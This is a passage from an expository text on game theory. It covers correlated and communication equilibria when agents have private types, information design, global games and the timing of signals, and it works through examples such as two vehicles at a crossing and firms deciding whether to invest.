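The obedience inequalities assume that everyone, including the mediator, knows the payoffs. When agents have types, the best recommendation may depend on information that only the agents have. The outcomes a mediator can achieve then depend on whether it knows nothing about the types, learns only what the agents report, or knows everything. In 1993, the economist Françoise Forges compared five ways of extending Aumann's definition to such games. They all reduce to ordinary correlated equilibrium when there is no uncertainty about the payoffs, but otherwise they can allow different outcomes.

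### A mediator that knows nothing about the types

A mediator that never learns the types can recommend a whole strategy to each agent, with an action for every type the agent might have. A hunter in the earlier example might be told "hunt the stag if you are fit and hares if you are lame". Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, compares this to a manual that covers every situation. The mediator's plan is a strategic-form correlated equilibrium if no agent who has read its whole manual gains by deviating from any part of it.

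In an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium, there is a recommended action for each of an agent's possible types, but the agent sees only the one for its actual type. The name comes from treating each type of each agent as a separate player.

The difference matters when the entry for one type reveals what another player will do. Suppose one player calls heads or tails, and a second player either calls too or stays out. The second player is equally likely to be a partner or a rival, and only he knows which. If he is a partner, both players get 1 when their calls match and 0 otherwise. If he is a rival, he gets 3 for calling the opposite side, 0 for calling the same side and 2 for staying out, and the first player gets 0 regardless. The mediator tosses a coin and tells the first player to call the result. In the second player's manual, the entry for a partner is to call the same side, and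 the entry for a rival is to stay out.

A rival who sees only his own entry stays out, because guessing a side would earn him 1.5 on average. A rival who sees the whole manual can read the first player's call in the partner's entry, call the opposite side and get 3. So the plan is an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium but not a strategic-form one. Every strategic-form correlated equilibrium also meets the agent-normal-form condition, because an agent who sees less has fewer ways to deviate profitably.

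Forges showed that the agent-normal-form definition is the one that extends Aumann's 1987 argument about rational players with a common prior. This definition is less useful to a designer, because something has to stop the rival from opening the partner's envelope, and Fujii knows of no realistic setting in which it arises naturally.

Neither kind of manual can make one agent's action depend on another agent's type. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives an example with two players who each have type 0 or 1. The plan is for both to play 0 if their types match and 1 if they differ. Suppose the types are independent and equally likely, and both players get 1 if they both follow the plan and 0 otherwise. Any entry in a player's manual is right for only one of the other player's types, so no pair of manuals succeeds more than half the time. A mediator that asks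 both players for their types can succeed every time. Neither player has a reason to lie, because a lie would lead the other player to take the wrong action.

The loss can be large even when agents want much the same thing. Fujii analyses a case that applies to volunteers choosing tasks when each can do only a random few. With 1,000 volunteers, 1,000 tasks and about 14 feasible tasks per volunteer, a coordinator who knows what everyone can do can almost certainly fill every task. If volunteers must choose knowing only their own abilities, even the best set of manuals fills at most about 64 per cent of the tasks on average.

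A device can also carry information about types without anyone reporting them. *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (2009) points out that the device's messages may reflect outside events that affect the types. For instance, if wet weather makes hunters lame, each hunter can learn something about the other's condition from a public rain gauge. A designer may find such an event easier to use than a report because the agents can't misreport it.

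### A mediator that has to ask

Usually the mediator has to ask the agents for their types. Roger Myerson introduced the resulting concept, communication equilibrium, in 1982, and Forges developed it further in 1986. Each agent privately reports a type. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that depends on all the reports, then privately tells each agent its own action. The agents know the rule in advance and can still lie or disobey.

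Take one agent. Let *t* be its true type and *r* the types of the others, and let *q*(*r* | *t*) be the probability it gives to *r* once it knows *t*. Let *μ*(*a*, *s* | *t*, *r*) be the probability that the mediator recommends *a* to this agent and *s* to the others after the reports *t* and *r*. The agent's payoff is *u*(*a*, *s*, *t*, *r*). The plan is a communication equilibrium if, for every true type *t*, every type *t*′ the agent might report, and every rule *f* that assigns an action to each recommendation,

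Σ *q*(*r* | *t*) × *μ*(*a*, *s* | *t*, *r*) × *u*(*a*, *s*, *t*, *r*) ≥ Σ *q*(*r* | *t*) × *μ*(*a*, *s* | *t*′, *r*) × *u*(*f*(*a*), *s*, *t*, *r*),

where both sums run over *r*, *a* and *s*, and the same holds for every other agent. The left side is the agent's expected payoff from reporting honestly and obeying. The right side is what it expects from reporting *t*′ and then replacing each recommendation *a* with *f*(*a*). The true types *t* and *r* still determine the payoff on the right, since a lie changes what the mediator does but not how urgent the agent's trip is.

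If *t*′ = *t*, the condition covers only disobedience, and if *f*(*a*) = *a*, it covers only lying. A designer who checks these two cases separately can miss a deviation that raises a player's payoff only when he both lies and disobeys. In the game with the partner and the rival, suppose that the mediator asks the second player which type he is and then gives him the entry for that type. A rival who answers honestly and stays out as told gets 2. If he answers honestly but calls a side, he averages 1.5. If he claims to be a partner and obeys, he matches the first player's call and gets 0. But if he claims to be a partner, is told "heads" and calls tails, he gets 3.

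Real mediators could use questionnaires, several rounds of questions, or hints instead of recommendations. A designer doesn't have to consider all of these, because of the revelation principle. As Zhang and Sandholm (2022) describe it in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, any outcome that some equilibrium with a mediator can produce is also possible when agents report their information honestly and the mediator tells them what to do.

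To see why, imagine a second mediator that asks each agent only for its type. It fills in the original questionnaires as an agent of that type would, runs the original procedure in private, and recommends to each agent the action that agent would have chosen at the end. Lying to this mediator has the same effect as imitating another type in the original procedure, and disobeying it has the same effect as choosing a different action at the end of that procedure. Since agents gained nothing from either deviation in the original procedure, they have no reason to lie or disobey here.

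The principle assumes that the mediator follows its published rule and keeps each report confidential. It also preserves only the equilibrium that the second mediator imitates. The simplified scheme may have other equilibria, including one in which every agent ignores it.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* extends the truthfulness and obedience condition to groups of up to *k* agents who share their types and recommendations, and lie and disobey together. In its simplest example, there are no types, and each of *n* players picks 0 or 1. If two or more players pick 1, they get 1 each and the rest lose 1. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. No player gains by deviating alone from the plan in which all pick 0, but any two can gain by deviating together. The stronger condition is the right one when a designer can't rule out collusion, or when one person may control several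 agents.

### A mediator that knows everything

If the mediator can check the agents' reports or already knows their types, the plan only has to satisfy obedience. Forges calls a plan that meets this condition a Bayesian solution. The mediator may also know things that none of the agents know, such as which of two roads is blocked. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, allow for this by separating the state, which affects payoffs, from the signals that agents receive about it. An agent's type is then the signal it already has.

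Let *w* be the state, and let *π*(*w*, *r* | *t*) be the probability that an agent of type *t* gives to the state *w* and the others' types *r*. The plan *μ* may now depend on the state and on everyone's true type. It is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every agent, every type *t*, every action *a* and every alternative *b*,

Σ *π*(*w*, *r* | *t*) × *μ*(*a*, *s* | *w*, *t*, *r*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*, *w*) − *u*(*b*, *s*, *w*)] ≥ 0,

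where the sum runs over *w*, *r* and *s*. This is the obedience inequality from the game without types, averaged over what the agent doesn't know. It contains no *t*′, because the agents report nothing. If there is only one possible state and one type for each agent, it becomes the original inequality.

The definition is useful even without such a mediator, which few designers have. Bergemann and Morris show that it describes exactly the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium when agents have their original signals and may also receive others. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, therefore treat the all-knowing mediator as a metaphor. An analyst who doesn't know what else the agents might learn can use the set of Bayes correlated equilibria to find every outcome worth preparing for. The best outcome in the set is also an upper limit on what a designer can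 achieve by informing the agents. If it isn't good enough, the designer has to change the payoffs or the available actions as well.

When agents act one after another, the mediator has to make recommendations at every stage. Makris and Renou describe a game in which the first player chooses top or bottom and the second chooses left or right without seeing that choice. If the mediator recommends complete strategies at the start and says nothing more, the first player gets 1. If the second player can see her choice, she can get 2 in equilibrium. The best plan gives her 2.5. The mediator recommends top or bottom to her with equal probability, then recommends left to the second player only if she obeyed. When he hears "left", he can't tell which action she took, and left is worth as much to him as right. She obeys because the mediator would otherwise recommend right.

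The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Definition | What the mediator knows | What each agent hears | What must not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic-form correlated equilibrium** | Nothing about types | An action for each type it might have | Changing any entry after reading them all |
| **Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium** | Nothing about types | The action for its true type | Disobeying |
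| **Communication equilibrium** | What the agents report | One action | Lying, disobeying, or both |
| **Bayesian solution** | The true types | One action | Disobeying |
| **Bayes correlated equilibrium** | The true types and the state | One action | Disobeying |

The strategic-form definition allows the smallest set of outcomes, which lies inside both the agent-normal-form set and the communication set. Neither of those two contains the other. The plan for the partner and the rival is in the agent-normal-form set but not the communication set, and the reverse is true of the plan for two players who must compare their types. Both sets lie inside the set of Bayesian solutions, which lies inside the set of Bayes correlated equilibria. The last two sets are the same if the agents' types together determine the state.

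The first four rows of the table are also the first four definitions in Forges's 1993 comparison. Her fifth, the universal Bayesian solution, describes everything players might believe about the state, the actions and one another's beliefs, instead of fixing the possible types in advance. She found that the differences between the other definitions disappear under this approach. Those differences still matter to a designer who starts from a fixed list of what each agent might privately know. *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (Forges 2006) re-examines some of the definitions because of a mistake in the 1993 paper.

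Fujii measures how much a mediator's knowledge of agents' types can improve welfare in a family of games that includes the volunteers' game. In these games, each extra contribution adds less to total welfare the more others already contribute, and each agent's payoff is what it adds to the total. The benchmark is the welfare that someone who knew every type and chose every action could achieve. If types are independent, the best plan that ignores them always reaches at least 63 per cent of this benchmark, and in some games it can do no better. A mediator that knows the types can always reach 100 per cent, but in one game a mediator that has to ask agents for their types reaches only 80 per cent. If types are correlated, the share guaranteed by the best plan that ignores them shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of agents *n* grows.

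A mediator that knows the agents' types can also do more harm, because it doesn't have to get them to report their types honestly and so has more plans to choose from, including bad ones. In a wider family of games with independent types, where agents may get more than they add, Fujii shows that even the worst communication equilibrium achieves half the benchmark. When the mediator knows the types, the worst obedient plan in one game achieves at most 44.1 per cent.

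### Two vehicles at a crossing

This example is original to this reference. Two vehicles reach a crossing together. Each driver's trip is urgent with probability 1/2, independently of the other's, and only that driver knows whether it is. Going first is worth 2 to an urgent driver and 1 to a non-urgent one. Yielding is worth 0, and a collision gives both drivers a large negative payoff. The example covers only devices that always send exactly one vehicle.

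The obedience condition is as easy to satisfy here as at a traffic light. If the mediator knew who was urgent, it could tell the urgent driver to go whenever there was only one. The total value would be 2 if both drivers were urgent, 2 if only one was, and 1 if neither was, for an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75.

Now suppose the mediator has to ask drivers whether their trips are urgent. Let *P*(urgent) be a driver's chance of going first after reporting an urgent trip, averaged over what the other driver might report, and let *P*(not) be the chance after reporting a trip that isn't urgent. A driver with an urgent trip reports honestly only if 2*P*(urgent) ≥ 2*P*(not). A driver whose trip isn't urgent reports honestly only if *P*(not) ≥ *P*(urgent). Both conditions can hold only if the two chances are equal, so a driver's report can't affect its chance of going first.

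A device may still favour one vehicle over the other. If the first goes with probability *P* whatever its driver reports, the second goes with probability 1 − *P*. The average value of a trip is 1.5, so the expected total is 1.5*P* + 1.5(1 − *P*) = 1.5 for any *P*. A device that treats the drivers alike must give each an even chance after every pair of reports. It does no better than a visible coin, which requires no reports.

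The signal therefore determines which vehicle goes, but the vehicles' reports cannot reveal which one should. The 0.25 is lost because that information has to come from the vehicles themselves. Asking them different questions would not recover it, because the revelation principle covers those questions too. Making both vehicles wait after some reports would not help either, because the two chances would still have to be equal and any time when neither moved would lower the total.

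The result depends on both types wanting to go first. A lame hunter, by contrast, has no reason to claim that he is fit. If some drivers preferred to go second, perhaps to let an engine cool, the mediator could learn that by asking. A designer can therefore start by asking whether an agent of one type would want the treatment meant for another. If not, unverified reports may be enough. Otherwise, something has to make the false report impossible or disadvantageous.

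A payment is the most familiar way to deter false claims of urgency. Suppose the mediator sends a driver who reports an urgent trip ahead of one who doesn't, and tosses a coin otherwise. Reporting an urgent trip raises a driver's chance of going first from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth 1 to an urgent driver and 0.5 to any other. If anyone who claims urgency must pay the other driver 0.75, only urgent drivers will claim it, and the drivers' expected total payoff rises by 0.25 to 1.75. Someone has to collect the money, though. Making drivers wait before they can claim urgency would also deter false claims, but the waiting would benefit nobody. The wait would have to lower a driver's payoff by at least 0.5 per claim. With an average of one claim at each meeting, drivers would lose at least 0.5 to gain 0.25.

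### Reports that agents can prove

Agents can sometimes back their reports with evidence, as when an ambulance crew shows its dispatch order. In a certification equilibrium, a concept that Zhang and Sandholm credit to Forges and Frédéric Koessler, the messages an agent can send depend on what it knows. The truthfulness condition then has to rule out only the lies that an agent is able to tell, and the obedience condition is unchanged. In one version, which Zhang and Sandholm call full certification, agents cannot lie but can stay silent.

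At the crossing, the total reaches 1.75 if urgent drivers can prove that they are urgent. The mediator treats any driver who offers no proof as not urgent. An urgent driver expects 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 from showing proof and 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 from withholding it, so urgent drivers show it. Other drivers have no proof to show.

Evidence helps only if the agents who can prove their type are the ones others would like to imitate. If only drivers without an urgent trip could prove their type, the mediator would have to accept silence from urgent drivers, and the other drivers would then stay silent too, to pass as urgent.

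When agents have partial evidence, so that the designer can detect only some lies, a scheme that relies on dishonest reports can achieve what no honest scheme can. Suppose that trips have three grades of urgency and a driver can exaggerate by one grade without detection, but not by two. The designer wants to give priority to grades 2 and 3. If everyone is to report honestly, a claim of grade 2 must earn priority, but then drivers of grade 1 will make that claim too. If only a claim of grade 3 earns priority, drivers of grade 2 will exaggerate to get it, while drivers of grade 1 cannot claim grade 3 without being detected.

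The usual revelation principle fails here because no honest scheme gives the same result. To exclude such cases, Zhang and Sandholm assume the nested range condition: if an agent can pretend to have certain information, it can also send every message that an agent who really has it can send. The three grades violate this condition because a grade 1 driver can pass for grade 2 but can't claim grade 3, which a real grade 2 driver can claim. When the condition holds, a designer needs to consider only honest reports.

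### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

Agents who can prove their private information often disclose it, because others assume the worst of an agent who stays silent. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, review reasons why this can fail. Disclosure may be costly, and others may not know whether an agent has any proof. The evidence may also reveal something the recipient can exploit.

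Their main example involves the last of these problems. One country offers another a division of some disputed territory, and a refusal means war. The second country may be weak or strong, and it has a weak point at one of two locations. The first country doesn't know its strength or which location is the weak point. A sneak attack on the right location benefits the first country, but an attack on the wrong one harms it more than a success would help. If it thinks the two locations are equally likely, it therefore doesn't attack. Inspectors could confirm the second country's strength, but they would also find its weak point.

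If the first country thinks the second is sufficiently unlikely to be strong, the only equilibrium of the kind that DiGiovanni and Clifton consider leads to war whenever the second country is strong. Both would be better off agreeing on a division that reflected that strength and avoided the losses of war. The option to invite inspectors doesn't prevent the war, because a strong country would expose itself to the sneak attack by proving its strength.

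DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a commitment device, such as a computer program, that reads the other side's device before it discloses anything or acts. The second country's device would admit inspectors only if the first country's device bound the first country to the agreed division and ruled out a sneak attack. In general, if every other device is the expected one, each device discloses its owner's type and carries out the agreed plan. If one agent has submitted a different device, the remaining devices share their owners' types with one another but not with that agent, and punish it.

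With such devices, equilibrium no longer requires truthfulness. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible plan can be an equilibrium if it gives every type of every agent at least as much as that type could get while being punished. The punishment may depend on the punishers' own types, but it must work without their knowing the type of the agent they punish. Plans that leave no way to benefit one agent without harming another can therefore always be equilibria. At the crossing, a driver could punish the other by going regardless, and the other could then do no better than yield and get 0. Any plan that gives every driver more than 0 can therefore be an equilibrium, including the one that achieves 1.75.

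A device that accepts only one exact counterpart is fragile, because a harmless difference in the code would trigger punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that simulate one another and cooperate if the others would disclose and cooperate. To prevent endless simulation, each program cooperates without checking with a small probability *ε*, using a shared random signal so that they all do so at the same time. An agent could exploit this by submitting a different program, but would gain at most (1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2 per cent of that payoff when *ε* is 0.01.

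The agents must be able to prove their types, read one another's devices and bind themselves to what those devices do. They also need a shared source of randomness. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough or able to make the necessary commitments. An agent that shares its code may also reveal its private information before it has decided to disclose anything. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that erases itself if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't. These measures would be excessive for drivers at a crossing, but they make more sense when revealing the information is dangerous and the agents have no third party they trust with it.

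### A limited budget of priority claims

If the same agents meet many times, a designer doesn't need evidence, payments or binding devices. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many similar decisions discourages agents from exaggerating in any one of them. Each agent may report each type only as often as that type should occur on average. Drivers who are urgent half the time would get enough priority claims for half of their meetings, so a claim used on an ordinary trip would be unavailable for an urgent one.

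Suppose the two drivers meet twice, each knows in advance how urgent their own two trips are, and each can claim priority once. If only one driver claims priority at a meeting, that driver goes first. Otherwise a coin decides. Each driver considers the other equally likely to claim at either meeting, so claiming gives a 3/4 chance of going first and not claiming gives 1/4. A driver with one urgent trip expects 2 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 1.75 from using the claim on that trip, and only 1.25 from using it on the other. A driver whose trips are equally urgent has to choose arbitrarily, which loses some value. The two drivers' expected total is 1.625 per meeting, halfway between the totals with the coin alone and with the all-knowing mediator.

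More meetings reduce the loss, because the share of urgent trips tends to get closer to one half.

| Meetings | Claims per driver | Expected total per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.625 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.73 |
| No limit | Half of meetings | Approaches 1.75 |

The budget works only if it matches how often each type occurs. A driver who is urgent 80 per cent of the time but can claim priority at only half of the meetings will often go without priority when urgent, while one who is rarely urgent will have spare claims. The designer therefore needs to know the frequencies in advance, and can't just ask the drivers, because every driver would like a larger budget. Urgency should also be roughly independent from one meeting to the next, since a driver with a month of emergencies would run out of claims.

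The calculation also assumes that drivers know all their trips before they start. Drivers who learn about each trip only as it comes have to guess whether to save a claim, and may try to make the other driver use up theirs. Someone also has to count the claims and prevent drivers from returning under a new name with a fresh budget. If agents meet only once, as two rivals facing a single decision may, there is no series of claims to ration, so the designer has to rely on evidence, payments or commitments.

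## Choosing what the signal reveals, to whom and when

Many plans usually satisfy obedience, so a designer still has to choose among them. If she knows something the agents don't, such as whether a market is growing, she also has to decide how much of it to reveal. Economists call this problem information design. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) assume that she commits to a rule for sending messages before she learns the state, so the agents know how to interpret her messages.

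### One message for both firms, or one each

Bergemann and Morris illustrate the choice between public and private messages with two firms, each deciding whether to invest. The market is good or bad with equal probability, and neither firm knows which. Suppose investing pays 0.5 in a good market and −1 in a bad one, plus *e* if the other firm also invests. Not investing pays 0. A government that wants as much investment as possible can base its messages to the firms on the state of the market.

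With no message, a firm that invests loses 0.25 on average, apart from *e*, so with a small *e* neither firm invests. If the government reveals the state, both invest in a good market and neither does in a bad one. The government can get more investment by saying "invest" every time the market is good and some of the time when it is bad. Let *p* be the probability that a given firm hears "invest" in a bad market, and *k* the probability that both do. A firm that hears "invest" obeys if

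*p* ≤ 0.5 + *e*(1 + *k*).

If *e* is positive, the firms' investments are strategic complements, so each firm gains more from investing when the other invests too. A larger *k* then relaxes the condition, so the government should have the firms invest together. A public signal does this because both firms hear the same message, which makes *k* equal to *p*. If *e* is negative, the investments are strategic substitutes, and the government should keep *k* as small as possible, which requires private messages. The table gives the highest *p* the firms will accept under three ways of linking the messages in a bad market.

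| Messages in a bad market | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public signal | 0.667 | 0.364 |
| Private and independent | 0.641 | 0.385 |
| Private, with as little overlap as possible | 0.625 | 0.400 |

With *e* = −0.1 and the least possible overlap, the two firms never both hear "invest" in a bad market. A firm that hears "invest" doesn't know whether the market is good and the other firm is also investing, or the market is bad and the other firm is staying out. The same uncertainty made private recommendations useful in Chicken, where the drivers' actions are also substitutes. The stag hunters' actions are complements, so a public signal suits them.

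This rule assumes that the government cares only about the total amount of investment. If it wants at least one firm to invest always, it needs private messages even when *e* is 0.1, because with the best public signal neither firm invests in a third of bad markets. With private messages, it can toss a coin in a bad market to decide which firm hears "invest". A firm that hears "invest" then believes there is a 2/3 chance that the market is good, and its expected payoff from investing is 2/3 × 0.6 − 1/3 × 1 ≈ 0.07.

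The signal that produces the most investment leaves the firms no better off than having no signal. At the highest *p* they will accept, investing gives them an average of 0. If the government revealed the state, each firm would average 0.3 with *e* = 0.1. Bergemann and Morris point out that a benevolent government might still hide information if each firm's investment also benefits the other, whether or not the other invests. In this example, investment in a bad market raises the firms' combined payoff if that extra benefit is above 0.9 per firm.

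Agents who already have good information are harder to influence. Suppose a single firm's own research identifies the state correctly with probability *q*, and the government's message can depend on the result. If *q* is at most 2/3, the government can still get the firm to invest in up to half of all bad markets, because the research alone would never persuade the firm to invest. At 80 per cent accuracy the limit falls to 30 per cent of bad markets, and at 90 per cent to 15 per cent.

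### Private estimates and global games

The two firms start with no private information about the market, but more often each agent has a slightly different estimate of the state. In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that such small differences can eliminate all but one equilibrium. Games of this kind are called global games.

Suppose a hunter who hunts the stag gets a payoff of *w* if the other hunter does too and *w* − 3 if not, while hunting hares still gives 0. The earlier example had *w* = 1. If both hunters know *w* exactly and it lies between 0 and 3, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares.

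Now suppose that every value of *w* over a wide range is equally likely beforehand, and that each hunter sees *w* with a small error, independent of the other's. A hunter whose estimate is above 3 hunts the stag whatever the other does. If her estimate is just below 3, she thinks there is about an even chance that the other hunter's estimate is higher than hers. The stag is then worth about *w* − 1.5 to her, which is well above 0, so she hunts it too. The same reasoning then applies to a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to 1.5. It also works upwards from 0, below which hares are always better, and again stops at 1.5. In the only equilibrium, each hunter hunts the stag if her estimate is above 1.5.

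This process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which each player's action is the best reply if the other is equally likely to take either action. The players don't always prefer this equilibrium. When *w* is about 1, both hunters know that the stag would be better for them, but they hunt hares. In the electronic mail game, which has the same structure, the chain starts with one player's certainty that the coin fell tails.

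If a forester publicly announces the exact value of *w*, both equilibria return for any value between 0 and 3. The hunters can hunt the stag together when *w* is 1, but nobody can predict from the payoffs alone whether they will. A designer who wants a predictable outcome may therefore prefer to leave agents with private estimates, while one who wants the best outcome may prefer to announce the value and then persuade the agents to expect that outcome.

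Public information can restore multiple equilibria even when it is inexact. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied global games to currency crises in 1998, and a standard model of this type shows how precise the public information has to be. A large number of speculators each decide whether to attack a currency peg. The peg falls if the share who attack is at least *θ*, its strength. An attack costs *c*, between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the peg falls. Speculators start with no information about *θ*, then all see one public estimate *z* of it, and each also sees a private estimate. The errors are independent and normally distributed. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let *α* be the precision of the public estimate and *β* that of each private one. There is only one equilibrium, whatever the public estimate says, exactly when

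*α*/√*β* ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

To see why, suppose speculators attack when their private estimate is below some cutoff *x*\*, so that the peg falls when its strength is below some *θ*\*. Two conditions determine these cutoffs. At strength *θ*\*, the share of speculators who attack must be exactly *θ*\*. A speculator whose estimate is exactly *x*\* must be indifferent, so she must think the peg will fall with probability *c*. Eliminating *x*\* leaves

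(*α*/√*β*)(*θ*\* − *z*) − Φ⁻¹(*θ*\*) = √(1 + *α*/*β*) × Φ⁻¹(*c*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. As *θ*\* rises, the first term increases at the rate *α*/√*β*, while Φ⁻¹(*θ*\*) increases at a rate of at least √(2π). If *α*/√*β* is no greater than √(2π), the left side always falls, so there is only one solution. Otherwise it rises over part of the range, and some public estimates allow three solutions.

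For example, if private estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the public estimate's standard deviation must be at least 0.2 to guarantee a single equilibrium. More precise private information allows more precise public information, but not in proportion. At a private standard deviation of 0.01, the public one must be at least 0.063, over six times the private one. Public information has such a strong effect because each speculator learns from it what the others have seen, as well as something about the peg.

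### When better public information does harm

Public information can also be harmful when there is only one equilibrium. In a 2002 model by Morris and Shin, each agent wants to choose an action close to an unknown state and also close to other agents' actions. Let *m*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that agents put on matching each other. They see a public signal of precision *α* and private signals of precision *β*, and in equilibrium they give the public signal the weight

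*α*/(*α* + *β*(1 − *m*)).

An agent who cared only about the state would give the public signal a weight of *α*/(*α* + *β*). Agents give it more weight than this because it also helps them predict what others will do, and any error in it shifts everyone's action in the same direction.

In this model, matching others has no value to society, because one agent's gain from being closer to the rest is offset by losses elsewhere. Welfare therefore depends only on how far actions are from the state. The average squared distance is

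(*α* + *β*(1 − *m*)²)/(*α* + *β*(1 − *m*))².

Differentiating welfare with respect to *α* shows that a slightly more precise public signal lowers welfare exactly when *α*/*β* < (2*m* − 1)(1 − *m*). This can happen only if *m* is above 1/2. The table shows the effect for *m* = 0.75 and private precision of 1.

| Public precision | Weight on the public signal | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
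| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model favours transparency for most plausible parameter values. The right side of the condition for harm is never greater than 1/8, so making the public signal more precise can do harm only while it is less than one eighth as precise as each agent's private information. Central banks, the main subject of the debate, usually have more precise information than that. Svensson also compared publishing a signal with publishing nothing. Publication is worse only if *α*/*β* < 2*m* − 1, so publishing a signal at least as precise as the private ones always improves welfare.

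Svensson's reply is convincing for a well-informed public body. But a poorly informed designer can still do harm. When agents care a great deal about matching each other, a public signal half as precise as their private signals can be worse than no public signal. The harm also depends on matching having no value to society, whereas it does have value for the stag hunters and for two drivers who want to avoid a crash.

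Other models give different answers. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) reports earlier findings that, when agents' private information is fixed, public information always raises total profit in a standard investment game but can lower it in a Cournot market. If agents can choose flexibly what to learn, more precise public information can lower total profit in the investment game but not in the Cournot market. Full disclosure is still always optimal when agents have this choice. As in Svensson's argument, a small improvement in public information can do harm even when complete information would be best.

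### A shared random threshold

A signal can help agents with slightly different estimates even if it reveals nothing about the state. In jessicata's (2018) *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, two players each choose X or Y. They get 1 each if both choose X, *u* each if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. The value of *u* is between 0 and 2, and each player sees it with an independent error of at most *ε*. They can agree on a rule beforehand but can't talk after seeing their estimates.

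Under the obvious rule, each player chooses Y if their estimate of *u* is above 1. When *u* is exactly 1, each estimate is equally likely to be above or below 1, so the players choose differently half the time. No other rule avoids this problem without shared randomness. Because the estimates contain errors, the probability that a player chooses Y changes continuously with *u*. If it is low at *u* = 0 and high at *u* = 2, it must be one half somewhere in between. At that value of *u*, the players fail to match half the time. If it isn't low at 0 or isn't high at 2, the player often makes the wrong choice when the right one is clear. So for any rule without shared randomness, there is some *u* at which the players fall at least 0.5 short of the best possible payoff.

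Now suppose both players see the same random number after forming their estimates. They use it to pick a shared threshold between 1 − √*ε* and 1 + √*ε*, and each chooses Y if her estimate is above the threshold. They choose differently only if the threshold falls between their two estimates. The estimates are at most 2*ε* apart and the range of thresholds is 2√*ε* wide, so this happens with probability at most √*ε*. If *ε* is 0.01, the threshold lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the players mismatch at most 10 per cent of the time, whatever the value of *u*. jessicata proves that their expected payoff is always within 2√*ε* + *ε* (0.21 in this example) of the best possible. The post extends the method to any number of players and actions, provided all players want the same outcome.

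The random threshold is better only in the worst case. If *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a fixed threshold of 1 and the random threshold both lead to a mismatch about one time in 300 when *ε* is 0.01. The random threshold spreads the mismatches over more values of *u*. This helps if an opponent can choose *u* to exploit a known rule, or if the designer has no reliable idea of which values are likely. An opponent who learned the random number before choosing *u* could exploit the random threshold just as easily, so the designer should keep the number secret until *u* is settled.

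### Before the first move or after it

The time at which agents see a signal can also decide whether it works. Forges and Ray describe a two-stage game due to Roger Myerson. In the first stage, player 1 chooses "out", which ends the game with 3 for each player, or "in", which leads to a second stage with these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

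Suppose a fair coin decides between top-right and bottom-left, and both players see it only after player 1 has gone in. Once he is in, neither player gains by ignoring the coin. Player 1 expects (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5 from going in and 3 from staying out, so he goes in. Player 2 also averages 4.5.

If the players see the coin at the start, player 1 stays out whenever it selects top-right, because going in would get him only 2. He goes in when it selects bottom-left. His average payoff is then (3 + 7)/2 = 5, and player 2's is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Their combined average falls from 9 to 7.5.

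Private recommendations at the start don't solve the problem either. Going in and then playing top gives player 1 at most 2, so he never plans to do it, whatever recommendation he gets. Player 2 can therefore expect him to play bottom if he goes in. She gets at most 3 from any signal that arrives only before the game.

Tossing the coin between the stages works because player 1 can no longer leave by the time he learns he has lost the toss. He would gain by seeing the result early, so a designer has to toss the coin after he has moved or hide the result from him until then. More generally, an agent should learn a device's outcome in time for the action it is meant to coordinate, but not before an earlier decision it might change.

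### Planning for the worst equilibrium

So far, the designer has assumed that agents will follow her plan whenever following it is an equilibrium. In the investment game with *e* = 0.1, the best public signal makes both firms invest in two thirds of bad markets. But a firm that hears "invest" thinks the market is good with probability 0.6. If it expects the other firm not to invest, its expected payoff from investing is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both firms to ignore the signal and never invest, even in good markets.

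Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, study what a designer can achieve if she expects the agents to play the equilibrium that is worst for her. They consider games where each agent chooses between a high and a low action, such as investing or not, and gains more from the high action when others take it. They also assume that in at least one state the high action is best for every agent whatever the others do. A good market is such a state here, since investing alone still pays 0.5.

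The designer's plan must now satisfy sequential obedience as well as obedience. Morris and colleagues explain this condition by imagining that the designer invites agents to take the high action in some random order. Each agent must want to accept even if she expects only those invited before her to accept. She doesn't know her place in the order, so she averages over the places she might have.

With two identical firms and a random order, a firm that hears "invest" thinks it is equally likely to be first or second. It therefore counts on getting *e* only half the time. If *p* is again the probability of recommending investment to both firms in a bad market, sequential obedience requires

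0.5 + 0.05 − *p*(1 − 0.05) > 0,

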